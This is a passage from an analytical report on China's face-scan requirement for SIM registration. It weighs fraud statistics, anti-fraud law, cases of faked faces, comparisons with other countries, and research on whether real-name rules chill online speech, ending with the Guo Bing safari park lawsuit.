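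Some Weibo users defended the scan as ordinary "technological progress". Kou writes that the majority welcomed it as a better way to fight cybercrime, but the surveys in the article do not support this because neither question was about face scans. In one, from 2018, 81.4 percent of 1,285 people said they felt safe storing their information on government websites. In the other, more than 90 percent supported the government in strengthening cybersecurity. A person could hold both views and still not want a phone company to film her.

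The Weibo comments don't reliably show what most people thought either. People annoyed by a rule are more likely to write about it, but censors may remove the angriest posts. Wang Peng, a legal scholar in Beijing, told Radio Free Asia that many people in China welcomed more surveillance, though Wang thought face recognition probably violated their privacy and was far more harmful when used by the police than by any individual.

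Jeffrey Ding, who then studied Chinese AI at Oxford University, thought the government wanted both to reduce internet fraud and to "keep tabs on everyone". He told the BBC that people had mostly worried about hackers and companies misusing their data, but increasingly seemed willing to criticise what the government might do with it. That autumn a law professor had sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou over compulsory face scans, and Fortune (2019) took the case as a sign that people on the mainland were uneasy about how common the technology had become. The government had meanwhile announced a working group to write standards for face recognition and put SenseTime, one of the country's largest sellers of the technology, in charge.

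## Have real names and face scans reduced fraud?

Face scans have probably made it harder to open a phone line in a stranger's name, but the official figures do not show whether they have reduced fraud. Recorded cases rose in 2020, the first full year of scanning. They fell later, after the police had punished hundreds of thousands of people for trading SIM and bank cards and helped raid scam centres abroad. Gangs could also get around the scan by paying people to register lines in their own names and hand them over.

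### Cases, losses and prosecutions

Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022) defines telecom and online fraud broadly, as any fraud that uses phones or networks to take property from a distance. This includes both callers who pretend to be police and fake online shops, which may never need a Chinese phone number.

Police registered 782,000 fraud cases in 2019, 3.1 percent fewer than in 2018, according to China Daily's *China captures 163,000 telecom, internet fraud suspects in 2019*. The face scan explains almost none of that fall, because it became compulsory only on 1 December. Xinhua's *China cracks 94,000 cases of telecom fraud in campaign* (2019), published at the end of a police campaign, reported that monthly cases had already fallen for five months in a row by early November. In 2020 police registered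 about 927,000 cases, nearly a fifth more than in 2019, and victims lost about 35 billion yuan, then worth about $5.4 billion.

That rise does not prove that the scan failed, because the pandemic kept people at home and online and gave swindlers new stories to tell. Police uncovered 16,000 frauds related to Covid-19 in the first half of 2020, according to China Daily's *Telecom fraud crackdown successful* (2020). The total for the year might have been higher without the scan.

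Many later announcements give only percentages. Cases fell by 23.8 percent in the first seven months of 2024, and Xinhua's *China sees 30% drop in criminal cases from January to July 2024* (2024) reported eleven consecutive monthly falls. That run must have ended, because officials date the current one from October 2025. The current run had lasted nine months by June 2026, and cases in the first half of that year were 15.6 percent lower than a year before, according to 袁 (2026), in *开局起步“十五五”丨公安部：上半年刑事案件同比下降16.5%，电诈发案连续9个月同比下降*.

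These are large falls, but total recorded criminal cases fell slightly faster, by 30.1 percent in the 2024 period and 16.5 percent in the first half of 2026. Crimes such as bicycle theft don't require a SIM card, so the face scan cannot explain the general decline. Whatever does explain it may have reduced fraud too.

Registration had not made most swindlers easy to catch either. MIIT counted every phone user as registered by January 2017, yet in 2019 the police solved only 200,000 fraud cases, about one for every four they recorded. China Daily's *China knits tight net against telecom, online scams* reports that they solved 322,000 in 2020. In 2025 they solved 258,000. This number can change because the police worked harder, because there was less fraud to solve, or because the remaining cases were more difficult.

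The number of prosecutions also depends on policing. Prosecutors charged 32,463 people with telecom and online fraud in the first half of 2020, 77.1 percent more than a year earlier (Xinhua, *Telecom, Internet fraud increasing in China*, 2020). They charged more than 50,000 in all of 2023 (Xinhua, *China prosecutes over 50,000 people for telecom, online fraud in 2023*, 2024). The number rose to 78,000 in 2024 (Xinhua, *China prosecutes more telecom fraud suspects in 2024*, 2025), even though recorded cases fell for much of that year.

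Arrests in northern Myanmar help explain the mismatch. More than 40,000 suspects had returned to China from there by November 2024, and about 29,000 of them had faced prosecution (Cao, 2025, *67,000 indicted for telecom fraud*). A fraud committed in 2022 might not reach a Chinese court until 2024. Prosecutors charged about 62,000 people in the first eleven months of 2025 (Yang, 2026, *62,000 people charged for telecom fraud from Jan-Nov in 2025*), down from 67,000 in the same months of 2024.

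Court figures come later still. Courts sentenced more than 338,000 people for telecom and online fraud between 2021 and 2025, according to *过去五年 全国法院一审审结电诈犯罪案件15.9万余件* (宋 and 曹, 2026). The number of cases they finished grew by 48.4 percent in 2023 but by only 1.2 percent in 2025. Officials present the slowdown as a success for enforcement. It could also mean that the courts had worked through much of the backlog of cases from Myanmar.

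The police said they saved people 187.6 billion yuan in 2020, more than five times the year's losses. That figure depends on a guess about how much people would have paid if nobody had stopped them. Losses can also change differently from the number of cases. Fake investment schemes now cause about 40 percent of all losses, while the most common scam, which promises commission for placing fake online orders, accounts for a quarter of cases, according to 李 (2026), in *公安部：我国电诈案件发案已连续8个月同比下降*. If there were fewer fake-order scams and slightly more investment scams, China could have fewer victims and larger losses.

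### Why the scan's effect is hard to isolate

The scan became compulsory in phone shops across mainland China on the same day, so there were no provinces with a later start date to use for comparison. Some shops began early, but the national figures do not separate out their customers. The rule also did not apply to existing lines, so any effect would have appeared slowly as people took out new numbers.

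Real-name registration and face scans overlapped with other measures against fraud. The Ministry of Public Security mainly credited a campaign against traded cards for a fall in cases in October 2021, according to Xinhua's *China continues to see fewer telecom, online fraud cases* (2021). In June 2026, ministry official Zhu Lei credited police operations, regulation of particular industries, technical countermeasures, public education and cooperation with other countries, according to Xinhua's *China's telecom fraud cases fall for 8 straight months* (2026). Face scans may be among the technical countermeasures, but neither explanation mentions them specifically.

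Police work abroad could by itself have changed the fraud figures. Joint operations closed more than 2,000 overseas scam centres and caught more than 80,000 suspects between 2021 and mid-2025, according to *Crackdown on telecom fraud yields results* (Wang, 2025). In 2019, the comparable figures were 90 centres and 4,276 arrests.

The police also stop some frauds before they become cases. In the first half of 2026, officers spoke in person with 2.9 million people to dissuade them from paying. Phone companies and the authorities blocked 3.6 billion scam calls in 2025, according to Caixin's *China Proposes New Law to Dismantle Cybercrime Supply Chains* (2026).

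The number of recorded fraud cases also depends on how many victims report them and how many the police record. Someone who has lost 500 yuan may not bother to go to the police, and someone who has lost her savings in a romance scam may be too ashamed. Publicity campaigns can persuade more victims to come forward, which raises the count even if fraud hasn't increased. Local police who have to show falling numbers have a reason to record fewer cases.

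Investigators could test the scan better by finding what share of the phone lines used in frauds had been opened by impostors, and comparing that share before and after December 2019. If it had dropped sharply, the scan would have made it harder for impostors to open lines, even in a year when total fraud rose. The published totals do not separate frauds that used such lines from other frauds.

### Real customers, rented cards

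The face scan does not stop people from registering a SIM in their own name and then selling it, so a gang can pay someone to do that. Gangs often want a bank card as well. They use the phone number to call victims and receive verification codes, and the bank account to collect the money and pass it on.

Eighteen months after the scan became compulsory, Li Ruiyi, a senior judge at the Supreme People's Court, said that many gangs had moved abroad and could still easily get Chinese SIM cards and bank cards (Macau Daily Times, *New judicial rules to strike telecom fraud*, 2021). The remark is strong evidence that the scan had not cut off the supply of cards, because the judge was explaining official policy and had no reason to play down its success. Prosecutors had also noticed the move abroad. The number of people leaving China to commit cybercrime more than doubled in 2020, according to China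 Daily, although the pandemic had made travel much harder.

The complaint came up again in January 2025, after the Chinese actor Wang Xing disappeared in Thailand and turned up in a scam centre in Myanmar. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, publicly asked how gangs there could still use registered Chinese numbers, and said China Mobile and the other operators owed people an answer.

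Swindlers also rely less on phone calls than they once did. The police said in June 2026 that they now mainly look for victims on internet platforms, then move the conversation to little-known chat apps. Some get victims to install special apps that let the gang charge the victims' accounts remotely. Others have victims hand over cash or gold, which avoids the checks on bank transfers. A face scan at the phone counter can hinder these schemes only where they still need a new Chinese number, for example to open the first social media account.

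### The 2020 campaign against traded cards

In October 2020 the State Council launched the "Card Breaking" campaign against people who sold, rented or lent SIM cards and bank cards. That December, Zhejiang University's *Reminders on Precautions Related to the “Revoke Card” Action* (2020) warned staff and students that offenders would face credit penalties and public exposure, and prosecution in severe cases. Universities had reason to worry because a student short of money might see little harm in selling a spare SIM.

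Within a year, the police had broken up 27,000 gangs that dealt in cards and had punished some 450,000 people, more than 1,000 of whom worked for banks or telecom companies. Dishonest employees are a separate problem for face scans because they may be able to get a line activated without the proper checks.

Criminal charges rose just as steeply. Prosecutors charged 137 people in 2018 with trading phone and bank cards or helping others to withdraw and move money, and 130,000 in 2022, according to *Prosecutions for telecoms, online fraudsters skyrocket* (Yang, 2023). The increase mostly reflects a decision to prosecute, since it is hard to believe that only 137 people were doing this in 2018. Helping cybercriminals became the third most prosecuted offence in the country, after reckless driving and theft. Two thirds of the suspects had no schooling beyond junior high, and just over half had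 no steady job.

Many of them were therefore poor people who had sold something for a small sum, and the penalties could far outlast the money. Caixin's *New Regulations on Telecom Fraud* (2024) describes Luo Ye, whom the police detained for renting out his bank card. His accounts were frozen and he ran into financial trouble. Rules in force since December 2024 set out how the authorities can restrict banking and credit services for people like him.

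The campaign is more likely than the face scan to have reduced fraud, because it dealt with willing sellers and because cases fell soon after it began. There were fewer cases in June, July and August 2021 than in the same months of 2020. But 2020 was an unusually bad year, so the comparison overstates the campaign's effect.

Prosecutors have since charged far fewer people with assisting cybercrime, an offence that covers providing technical support as well as cards. They charged over 140,000 people in 2023. In the first eleven months of 2025 they charged just over 29,000, according to China Daily's *Prosecutors put heat on telecom fraud* (2026). There may be fewer sellers, or prosecutors may have started to let minor offenders off or charge them with something else.

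### What the anti-fraud law added

The Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law took effect on 1 December 2022, exactly three years after the face scan requirement. Article 9 requires phone companies to carry out real-name registration thoroughly, but the law does not mention faces. Most of the new duties apply after the sale.

Article 10 forbids anyone to take out more SIM cards than the state allows. An official notice from October 2016 had already set the limit at five per company. The law also requires MIIT to set up a way for companies to check how many cards a person holds and to share warnings about risky customers. Such a limit prevents Li Na from selling SIM cards in large numbers, though it doesn't prevent her from selling one.

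Under Article 11, phone companies must recheck the identity of anyone whose line shows signs of fraud, and may limit or suspend the line if the person doesn't pass. This partly makes up for the weakness of a single scan. If Li Na sells her SIM and the buyer starts calling hundreds of strangers, the company can ask her, as the registered owner, to verify her identity again. She can still pass if she is willing to help the buyer again, but she has to take the risk a second time. An honest customer with unusual habits may lose phone service in the meantime, so Article 32 requires the company to give reasons and hear appeals.

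Article 31 bans selling, renting or lending SIM cards, bank accounts and internet accounts. It also bans helping others pass real-name verification, which would cover a man who scans his face so that a gang can use the phone line. Offenders lose what they earned and pay a fine of up to ten times that amount, or up to 200,000 yuan if they earned little or nothing. Serious cases can bring up to 15 days in detention.

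A company that fails to register its customers properly can now be fined up to 5 million yuan, compared with a maximum of 30,000 under the 2013 phone rules. The law also restricts machines that hold many SIM cards at once, and it lets the immigration authority stop people from leaving for places known for scams if their trip looks highly suspicious.

| How a gang gets a Chinese number | Does a face scan at the sale stop it? | Other measures |
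|---|---|---|
| Uses a stolen or borrowed identity card | Usually | Customers can look up the lines in their names |
| Pays someone to register and hand over the SIM | No | Ban on resale, card limits, later rechecks |
| Bribes an employee | Only if the employee cannot bypass it | Penalties for staff and companies |
| Buys a line opened before December 2019 | No | Rechecks after suspicious use |
| Fakes the owner's face | Only if liveness detection works | Rechecks, a clerk who watches the scan |

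### Deceived cameras and stolen faces

Criminals have used manipulated images to pass face checks in China. The best-known cases come from payments, tax and banking, where customers complete the checks at home, unsupervised.

In one early case, a group in Zhejiang province turned photos of strangers into moving three-dimensional images and used them to open Alipay accounts, seeking the rewards that Alipay paid for new customers. They made tens of thousands of yuan before a court in the city of Quzhou convicted them. Chinese press reports from 2021 described a larger case in Shanghai, in which two people bought photos and identity details, animated the photos to pass a face check, and set up shell companies that issued false tax invoices worth more than 500 million yuan (about $76 million). Prosecutors charged them both.

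In the third case, a Beijing woman lost about 429,000 yuan in June 2021 to swindlers who posed as police. Her bank's records showed that someone had passed its face check several times from an internet address in Taiwan while she was in Beijing. She sued the bank, and a Beijing court rejected her claim in 2022. A bank that relies on a face check may therefore treat a successful scan as proof that the customer approved the payment, leaving the customer to explain how someone else passed the check.

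Face-swapping can also deceive a person directly. In 2023 a businessman in Fuzhou sent 4.3 million yuan to a swindler who used it to pose as his friend on a video call. The scam involved no identity check, and better checks at phone shops might not have prevented it.

These cases prove that fakes can work, but they don't show how often. For a gang that only wants a phone line, using a fake is probably not worth the effort while people will sell a genuine one cheaply. The danger is greater when a phone company registers customers through an app, because no clerk is there to notice that the camera is being shown a picture.

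Face photos for such fakes are cheap. Those that *Beijing News* found on sale in 2019 cost about an eighth of a yuan each. Sellers do not always say where the photos come from, but in at least one case the people pictured had taken them to prove who they were. In December 2020 sellers offered fans the photos that dozens of celebrities had taken for Health Kit, Beijing's Covid status app. The app let users look up another person's status with a name and identity number, and it displayed that person's photo with the result. The city changed the feature after the press reported the sales.

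Stolen personal data also helps fraudsters who don't need to pass a face scan. Sun Qian, a deputy head of the national prosecution service, said in 2023 that they use it to build profiles of their victims and adapt their stories. In 2025 prosecutors charged 6,142 people with publishing or trading personal information and related crimes, including the use of stolen-data collections held abroad, according to 程 (2026). If a phone company's registration photos leaked, criminals could use photos collected to prevent fraud to commit more of it. The published cases do not include a proven leak of that kind from the SIM scan itself.

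### Hong Kong, Pakistan, Indonesia and South Korea

Other governments register SIM cards for the same stated reason. Hong Kong has required real names for new SIM cards since March 2022 and for all prepaid cards since February 2023, but not face scans. Phone scams had roughly tripled there by late 2025. In 2025 as a whole, deception of all kinds fell by 2.9 percent, less than the 5.9 percent fall in overall crime, according to the Hong Kong government's *Law and order situation in Hong Kong in 2025*.

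Hong Kong's experience is good evidence that registering every SIM under a real name does not by itself keep phone fraud down. It is much weaker evidence that a face scan would have helped, since gangs can still call from abroad or buy registered cards where scans are required. Reducing fraud was also not the only reason for the rule. Deng Zhonghua, a senior Beijing official, said in 2021 that it would protect national security.

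Pakistan has checked SIM buyers' fingerprints against a national database for about a decade, so it has had more time than China to see how well a biometric rule works. Officials there say that stolen fingerprints still undermine registration, and they want a second biometric check, possibly of the iris, according to *Pakistan weighs iris biometrics for SIM registration as identity theft persists* (Macdonald, 2026). Fingerprints are hard to lend, but criminals found ways to copy them, and a stolen iris scan would be as hard to replace as a stolen fingerprint.

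Indonesia made face verification compulsory for new SIM cards on 1 July 2026, according to CNN Indonesia's *Registrasi nomor HP baru wajib verifikasi wajah mulai pekan depan!* (2026). Customers previously registered with an identity number and a family card number, which anyone who had seen the documents could enter. The government introduced face scans for much the same reason as China. The rule is five months old, which is too new for a fair test of its effect on fraud.

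South Korea announced a similar check in December 2025 and began a trial that month, with plans to extend it in March 2026. A customer's live face has to match the photo on an identity card before a new phone line opens. The government wanted to stop criminals from opening lines in other people's names for phone scams, known in Korea as "voice phishing". Earlier that year, hackers had stolen data on more than 20 million customers of SK Telecom, the largest operator, which made a check based on personal details look even weaker. The ministry in charge said the system would not store the face data.

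South Korea is the most useful comparison for judging China's motives. Its Constitutional Court struck down a real-name rule for websites in 2012, partly to protect anonymous speech, but the government still chose a face check for phone lines. So a state can want face scans only to fight fraud. In China, the scan also links people's identities to the accounts they post from, because most platforms identify users by phone number.

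## Do people speak less freely when they are registered?

Registration probably keeps some people from writing about politics, but the research doesn't show how many. A large study of Weibo found no clear fall in posts after the real-name deadline of March 2012, but the users who went silent had written more about politics than similar users who stayed. In South Korea, a real-name rule for websites had mixed effects on abuse and little lasting effect on how much people posted.

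Someone might stay off Weibo because they fear that the police will trace a post to them, or that other users will find out who they are or where they live. Someone who has moved abroad and given up their Chinese phone number may be unable to open an account. People often call all of this a "chilling effect", but the causes need different remedies. Hiding users' provinces from readers, for example, would protect them from hostile strangers but not from the police.

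### Weibo before and after the deadline

Fu, Chan and Chau (2013), in *Assessing Censorship on Microblogs in China*, collected posts from about 350,000 Weibo users with at least 1,000 followers each. To test the real-name rule, they compared the 99 days before 16 March 2012 with the 99 days starting on that date. Of the 166,725 users who posted in the earlier period, 57,155 (34.3 percent) posted nothing in the later one.

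That figure doesn't establish a mass retreat, because people often give up social media and the study has no comparable figure for an ordinary spring. The total number of posts declined gradually for about a month after the deadline and then recovered. A statistical test could not distinguish the decline from normal variation.

After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that users who gave a mainland location had about twice the odds of going silent as those who gave Hong Kong, Macau, Taiwan or "other", where the rule did not apply. The odds were 1.7 times as high for ordinary users as for "VIP" users, whose identities Weibo had already confirmed. Fear of registration could explain both results, but mainland users also had more to fear from the authorities in general, and many VIP users were public figures with professional reasons to keep posting.

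The strongest evidence comes from what people had written before the deadline. Fu and colleagues compared 3,000 silent users with 3,000 who kept posting, matched by gender and province and with similar numbers of followers and posts. The silent users had mentioned the "two meetings", the yearly sessions of the legislature and its advisory body, 5.7 times as often as the others, and Wang Lijun, a central figure in that spring's biggest political scandal, 4.9 times as often.

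However, Women's Day and White Day, a romantic holiday, also appear high on the list of words that set the silent users apart, and neither is politically sensitive. Both fall in the first half of March, like the two meetings, so the list may partly reflect when these people were posting rather than what they cared about.

On 15 March, the day before the deadline, the Communist Party removed Bo Xilai, its chief in the city of Chongqing, in the same scandal. Censorship probably increased, and an internet crackdown followed in April. Either could also have driven people away. Some users may have switched to new accounts, which the study could not detect. The researchers called their findings preliminary.

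### A rule that few people obeyed

Few Weibo users had registered by the deadline, and Sina soon lifted its restrictions on those who had not. Much of the silence the study found therefore cannot have been caused by people handing over their identity numbers.

A weakly enforced registration rule can still frighten people. Lee and Liu cite research showing that people speak more freely online because they think others will have trouble identifying them. News about registration could weaken that belief even among users who never registered.

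Many people kept discussing politics, though. On 2 May 2012 a well-known scholar posted a comment about Chen Guangcheng, a blind activist who had sought protection at the US embassy. In about an hour and a half, 6,193 users reposted it 6,800 times before Weibo's censors blocked it. During the Bo scandal, microbloggers used code words, according to GISWatch, an annual review of internet rights. They called Chongqing "tomato", because the Chinese word for tomato sounds like "western red city", and Wang Lijun "head nurse".

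Code words help a post get past a keyword filter, but they do not hide who wrote it. Their use suggests many people worried more about deletion than about the police, or thought the police would not bother with them. *Managing the micro-self*, based on 22 interviews with Weibo users and editors in 2012 and 2013, rejects the idea that users simply obeyed or resisted. It describes internet companies as go-betweens in a negotiation between users and the state.

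Registration could still discourage some people from speaking, despite these accounts. A famous scholar's identity was already public, and people who repost a popular comment can feel safe because many others are doing the same. Phelim Kine worried about people like a clerk who has seen her boss take a bribe. If she decides not to write about it, counting posts won't show that she held back.

Registration may also make people more careful without silencing them. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media*, a paper by Zhang, compared two Chinese forums for stock investors that introduced real-name checks at different times after the Cybersecurity Law. Information quality on the forum that had introduced the checks improved relative to the other, mainly because existing users changed their behavior. Investors benefit if people stop inventing stories about companies. But the same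 caution could stop an employee from exposing a real fraud, and measuring the quality of the remaining posts would not reveal that loss.

### South Korea's experiment

South Korea's rule worked much like China's back-end real-name system. Large websites had to verify people before letting them post, usually by having a credit agency check their name and resident registration number. The government wanted to reduce abuse after several cases around 2005 in which anonymous posters attacked people or exposed their identities.

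Accounts differ on when South Korea's real-name rule was introduced and extended. An article relayed by Poynter (2012), a US journalism institute, dates the first rule, for political websites, to 2003 and the last extension to 2008. Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, date the rule for election forums to 2005. The best source for the general rule is the judgment that ended it, the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5*, of 23 August 2012. It dates the law to January 2007 and its extension to all sites with 100,000 daily users to January 2009. The law took effect in July 2007 and covered 35 websites that year and 153 in 2009.

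Cho and Kim used posts from two political forums. One belonged to a large web portal and let people use pseudonyms. The other belonged to a newspaper and already displayed real names, so the law should have made less difference there. The researchers counted posts containing any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the law took effect, then did the same for the previous summer, when nothing had changed.

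| Forum | Year | Posts with swear words, first 60 days | Posts with swear words, next 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portal, pseudonyms | 2007 (law took effect) | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Portal, pseudonyms | 2006 (no law) | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Newspaper, real names | 2007 (law took effect) | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Newspaper, real names | 2006 (no law) | 6.88% | 5.17% |

Swearing on the portal rose in 2006 and fell in 2007, so the law may well have made people more polite, though it is less clear which people. The totals suggest it was frequent posters, but when the researchers followed individuals, they found that occasional posters became less likely to swear again and frequent posters became more likely to.

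The researchers also tracked 52 "slanderous" expressions, including rude nicknames for the president and other politicians, and these became less common on the portal too. The fall could mean that people had stopped abusing one another, or that they had become more nervous about mocking the powerful.

The law seems to have reduced participation only briefly. In the first three weeks, posts on the portal's forum fell from 462 a day to 388, while the number of people posting hardly changed. Over six months both numbers rose, but South Korea's presidential election that December gave people more to discuss. Slight evidence suggests that some people left. Of those who had posted on the portal in the month before the law, 31 percent posted again in the month after it, compared with 37 percent over the same period in 2006.

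Most large Korean websites already checked identities at sign-up, so existing members did not have to do anything new. The law may mostly have reminded them that they were traceable. Making people register for the first time could have a larger effect, especially in a country that punishes political criticism more harshly than South Korea does.

A later study found the opposite on abuse. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, examined 13,219 comments on 26 news sites during the two-week election campaign of spring 2012. The government had announced it would drop the rule, and 21 of the sites had already stopped checking identities. Abusive words appeared in 18.1 percent of comments on the sites that still checked and 11.5 percent on those that did not.

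Readers could also log in with a social media account, which showed their profile beside the comment. Of the comments posted this way, 10.7 percent were abusive, compared with 17 percent of the others. People may therefore care more about what other readers think of them than about whether an official could find them.

That conclusion needs caution because nobody assigned the sites or the login methods at random. The sites that kept checking may have had angrier readers. Very active commenters wrote 48 percent of the comments there, compared with 21 percent on the other sites. Someone planning to insult a politician might well choose not to attach a personal profile. Cho and Kwon adjusted for how much people wrote but could not adjust for temperament.

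### Why South Korea gave the rule up

In July 2011, data was stolen from Cyworld and the web portal Nate. Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users* argues that South Korea's real-name rule made the theft worse. That December, the regulator announced that it would repeal the rule. Its research had found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9 percent, according to Poynter.

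All eight judges of South Korea's Constitutional Court voted to end the rule requiring real names online, according to Lee (2012), in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*. They accepted that preventing defamation was a legitimate aim and that checking identities could help. They also rejected the argument that the rule amounted to censorship, since it did not depend on what people wrote.

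The judges objected mainly that the state had less intrusive ways to deal with abuse. Police could often trace an offender through a network address, websites could remove or temporarily block a post, and victims could sue. A careful offender could avoid being traced by using someone else's computer, but could also evade registration with someone else's name and number. The judges said the rule treated all citizens as potential wrongdoers for the convenience of investigators.

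The Constitutional Court of Korea also found that the benefits were small. Social networks were exempt, users could move to foreign websites, and the regulator's evidence did not show a significant fall in defamatory posts. Websites had to keep identity records until six months after a post came down, possibly indefinitely, which increased the risk of leaks. The judges reasoned that people who were unsure what the law prohibited would probably stay silent, including many with nothing unlawful to say.

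The last point was a judgment about how people behave, not a measurement. It is plausible, but the studies of Korean forums give it only modest support. They also could not show whether people who left had stopped speaking or had moved to foreign websites. Chinese users have fewer foreign sites to move to.

Some observers thought better of the rule. *Freedom of expression and the verification of identity policy in Korea* (2012) calls it a partial success that kept public support. The idea also came back. In 2021 a parliamentary subcommittee passed a bill to make websites display users' account IDs, and civil liberties groups called it unconstitutional, according to Asia Business Daily's *Can We Reduce 'Akple'?* ("Akple" is Korean slang for malicious comments.)

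### When other users can see more

Researchers can use Weibo's display of users' locations to study the effect of being exposed to the public separately from the effect of being traceable by the police, because the police could already get users' network addresses from the company.

Weibo extended user location disclosure to all posts at noon on 28 April 2022, 16 minutes after announcing the change. Yang and Xu (2025), in *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions*, were already recording comments on 165 government and media accounts. Their system checked every five minutes, so it caught many comments before censors could remove them. For about 12 hours, a glitch also showed locations on older comments, which let the researchers see where people had been posting from before the change.

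Officials had presented the display partly as a defence against foreign interference, but overseas users kept commenting, and their comments on international news briefly rose from 0.41 to 0.78 per post. On posts about a particular province, however, the average number of comments from people in China among the top 20 fell from 8.21 to 0.42, and a smaller share of those that remained were critical.

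Yang and Xu think people feared other users, not the state. If they had feared the state, they should have been most careful about criticising their own province, where officials could most easily punish them. Instead, people from other provinces stayed away longer. Insults about where someone came from also increased. In one exchange, a user in Fujian brought up the "mafia" in the north-east, and others replied with remarks about Fujian's swindlers.

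This explanation is convincing for the later weeks but less so for the first reaction. Comments by outsiders initially fell from 6.10 to 0.42 per post and those by locals from 1.85 to 0.15, a drop of more than 90 percent for both groups. The locals had less reason to fear regional insults, and some may have taken the new label as a reminder that someone was watching. But a general fear of the state should also have reduced comments on national and international issues, and those did not fall. The study ended on 9 May, so it can't show whether people later got used to the labels.

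Registration can also expose people when their personal data leaks. Chinese social media users interviewed for *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon* (2026) said that real-name registration and visible locations made doxxing (publishing someone's private details so that others can harass them) easier. A phone number can connect a person's accounts on several platforms, and a visible province narrows the search. These are users' perceptions rather than a count of cases, but anyone who shares them has a reason to post less.

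There is less evidence about the large accounts that have had to show their owners' legal names since 2023. Global Voices' *New policy requires Chinese influencers to display their personal information on Weibo* (2023) reports that Weibo planned to start with accounts with more than a million followers. Freedom House reports that some people closed their accounts over the rule, but this doesn't show how many popular writers left or became more cautious.

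Evidence from outside China suggests that being identifiable doesn't always change people's behavior much. When X, formerly Twitter, stopped showing who had liked a post, people did not become more willing to like posts from accounts that might embarrass them, such as extremists or sex workers, according to *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026). But liking a post takes less courage than writing a critical comment, and X users do not face the same risks as Weibo users.

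### People who cannot register

People abroad who are not afraid to speak on Chinese platforms may still be unable to, because many apps require a phone number they do not have. In March 2024, Ju (2024, *Blocked by Numbers*) tested 33 social apps in 58 countries. In 664 of the 1,914 app-country combinations (35 percent), the app was missing from the local app store, did not accept phone numbers from that country, or both. The international version of Weibo accepted numbers from only 29 countries, while WeChat was open in all 58.

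Some platforms have tightened their rules for existing users too. Douban, a site once known for relatively liberal discussion, used to accept foreign phone numbers but later told overseas users to provide a mainland number or a Chinese identity document, the South China Morning Post reported. Chinese citizens abroad could stay on the site if they were willing to identify themselves, but foreigners who had neither could not. South Korea's rule similarly prevented foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number from posting on the sites it covered.

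Ju also surveyed 65 people at particular risk, such as dissidents, activists and members of ethnic minorities. Forty-three percent had found that an app did not accept their country's phone numbers, and 49 percent had been asked for identity documents. Nearly a fifth said they usually deleted apps with such barriers, while 29 percent kept a separate phone for Chinese apps. The sample is small and was not meant to represent all Chinese people abroad, but it shows that fear can keep people off an app even when they are able to register, as when someone deletes it rather than upload a passport.

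Downloads of the affected apps outside China fell by 82 percent, from 32 million in 2017 to 5.7 million in 2023. Downloads of Chinese social apps without these barriers also fell, by 40 percent. If the affected apps had declined at that rate, they would have had about 19 million downloads in 2023, so the barriers might explain the difference of about 13 million.

Even that may be too high, because Ju tested the barriers in 2024 and could not show that each had existed throughout the decline. Companies also leave markets for commercial or legal reasons. Douyin is hard to get abroad partly because its owner offers TikTok there instead. Ju suspects that Beijing deliberately keeps out users from some regions, but also notes that no Chinese rule tells companies how to treat users abroad, which suggests that the varied pattern is at least partly the companies' own choice.

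### What does a face scan add?

None of these studies separates the effect of a face scan from that of registration, so whether the scan has made people more cautious is an open question. The 2012 Weibo study and the Korean studies cover years before Chinese phone shops had to scan faces. Yang and Xu compared a few weeks in 2022, when the scan rule did not change, and Ju examined phone numbers and app stores.

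Face scans could have little extra effect on most people's speech, because a phone line in their own name already made them traceable. The scan matters more to someone who would otherwise have used a borrowed identity card, such as a person who wants to report corruption but does not trust the police. If it silenced a few thousand such people, the total number of posts would hardly change, but the public might lose some of its most important information. A scan could also make other customers feel watched, even if it made them no easier to trace.

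A better test would compare people who got new phone numbers shortly before and shortly after 1 December 2019. If the two groups were otherwise alike and those who had been scanned wrote less about politics, the scan would be the likely cause. Researchers would need to link phone companies' activation dates to social media posts without identifying the users. They would also have to allow for people who bought a number early to avoid the scan, since those people may have been the most outspoken to begin with.

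## Can people in China refuse a face scan?

Residents of a housing compound can insist on another way to enter, and app users can often insist on another way to verify their identity. Someone buying a SIM card in a shop will probably have to accept a face scan or leave without the card, although the real-name duties in the Cybersecurity Law and the anti-fraud law do not mention faces.

Chinese law requires companies to identify their customers, but it also limits what they may do with face data. A company can usually obey both sets of rules by checking identity another way. The rules conflict when the company or its regulator accepts only a face scan. Most of the limits on face data date from 2021 or later, after the country's best-known lawsuit over face scans began.

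### Guo Bing and the safari park

In April 2019 Guo Bing, who teaches law at Zhejiang Sci-Tech University, paid 1,360 yuan for an annual pass to Hangzhou Safari Park for himself and his wife. The park took their photos and recorded their names, identity numbers and fingerprints. Pass holders scanned their fingerprints to enter. In July the park texted them about activating face recognition, and in October it switched off the fingerprint gates and told them that nobody could enter without registering a face.

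Guo asked for a refund, but the park refused. He told Sixth Tone that when he went to the park, he found staff scanning visitors with their phones (*A Professor, a Zoo, and the Future of Facial Recognition in China*). He sued on 28 October 2019, asking the court to declare the compulsory fingerprint and face rules invalid, order the park to delete his data, and award him compensation.

In November 2020, the Fuyang District People's Court awarded him 1,038 yuan (678 yuan for his loss under the contract and 360 yuan for travel) and ordered the park to delete his photo and other facial data. On 9 April 2021, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ordered the park to delete his fingerprints too, because it no longer used them. Both courts rejected his other claims, and the provincial high court later refused to reopen the case.

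China Justice Observer's *China's First Facial Recognition Case* (2021) explains the courts' reasoning in English. The courts based their decision on what Guo had agreed to. When he bought the pass, he knew about the fingerprints but not that the park would use his photo for face recognition, so the park could not change the terms on its own. But the courts also held that the face rule had never become part of his contract, so he had no direct stake in whether it was valid.

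The ruling left the park free to demand face scans from other customers. According to Shen, in *China’s first facial-recognition lawsuit comes to an end with new ruling*, state media announced that people could now "bravely say no to facial recognition", but the appeal court had not examined whether the park could turn away customers who refused. The Shanghai newspaper *Xinmin Evening News* (2020) had made a similar complaint about the first judgment, saying that it solved only one man's problem.

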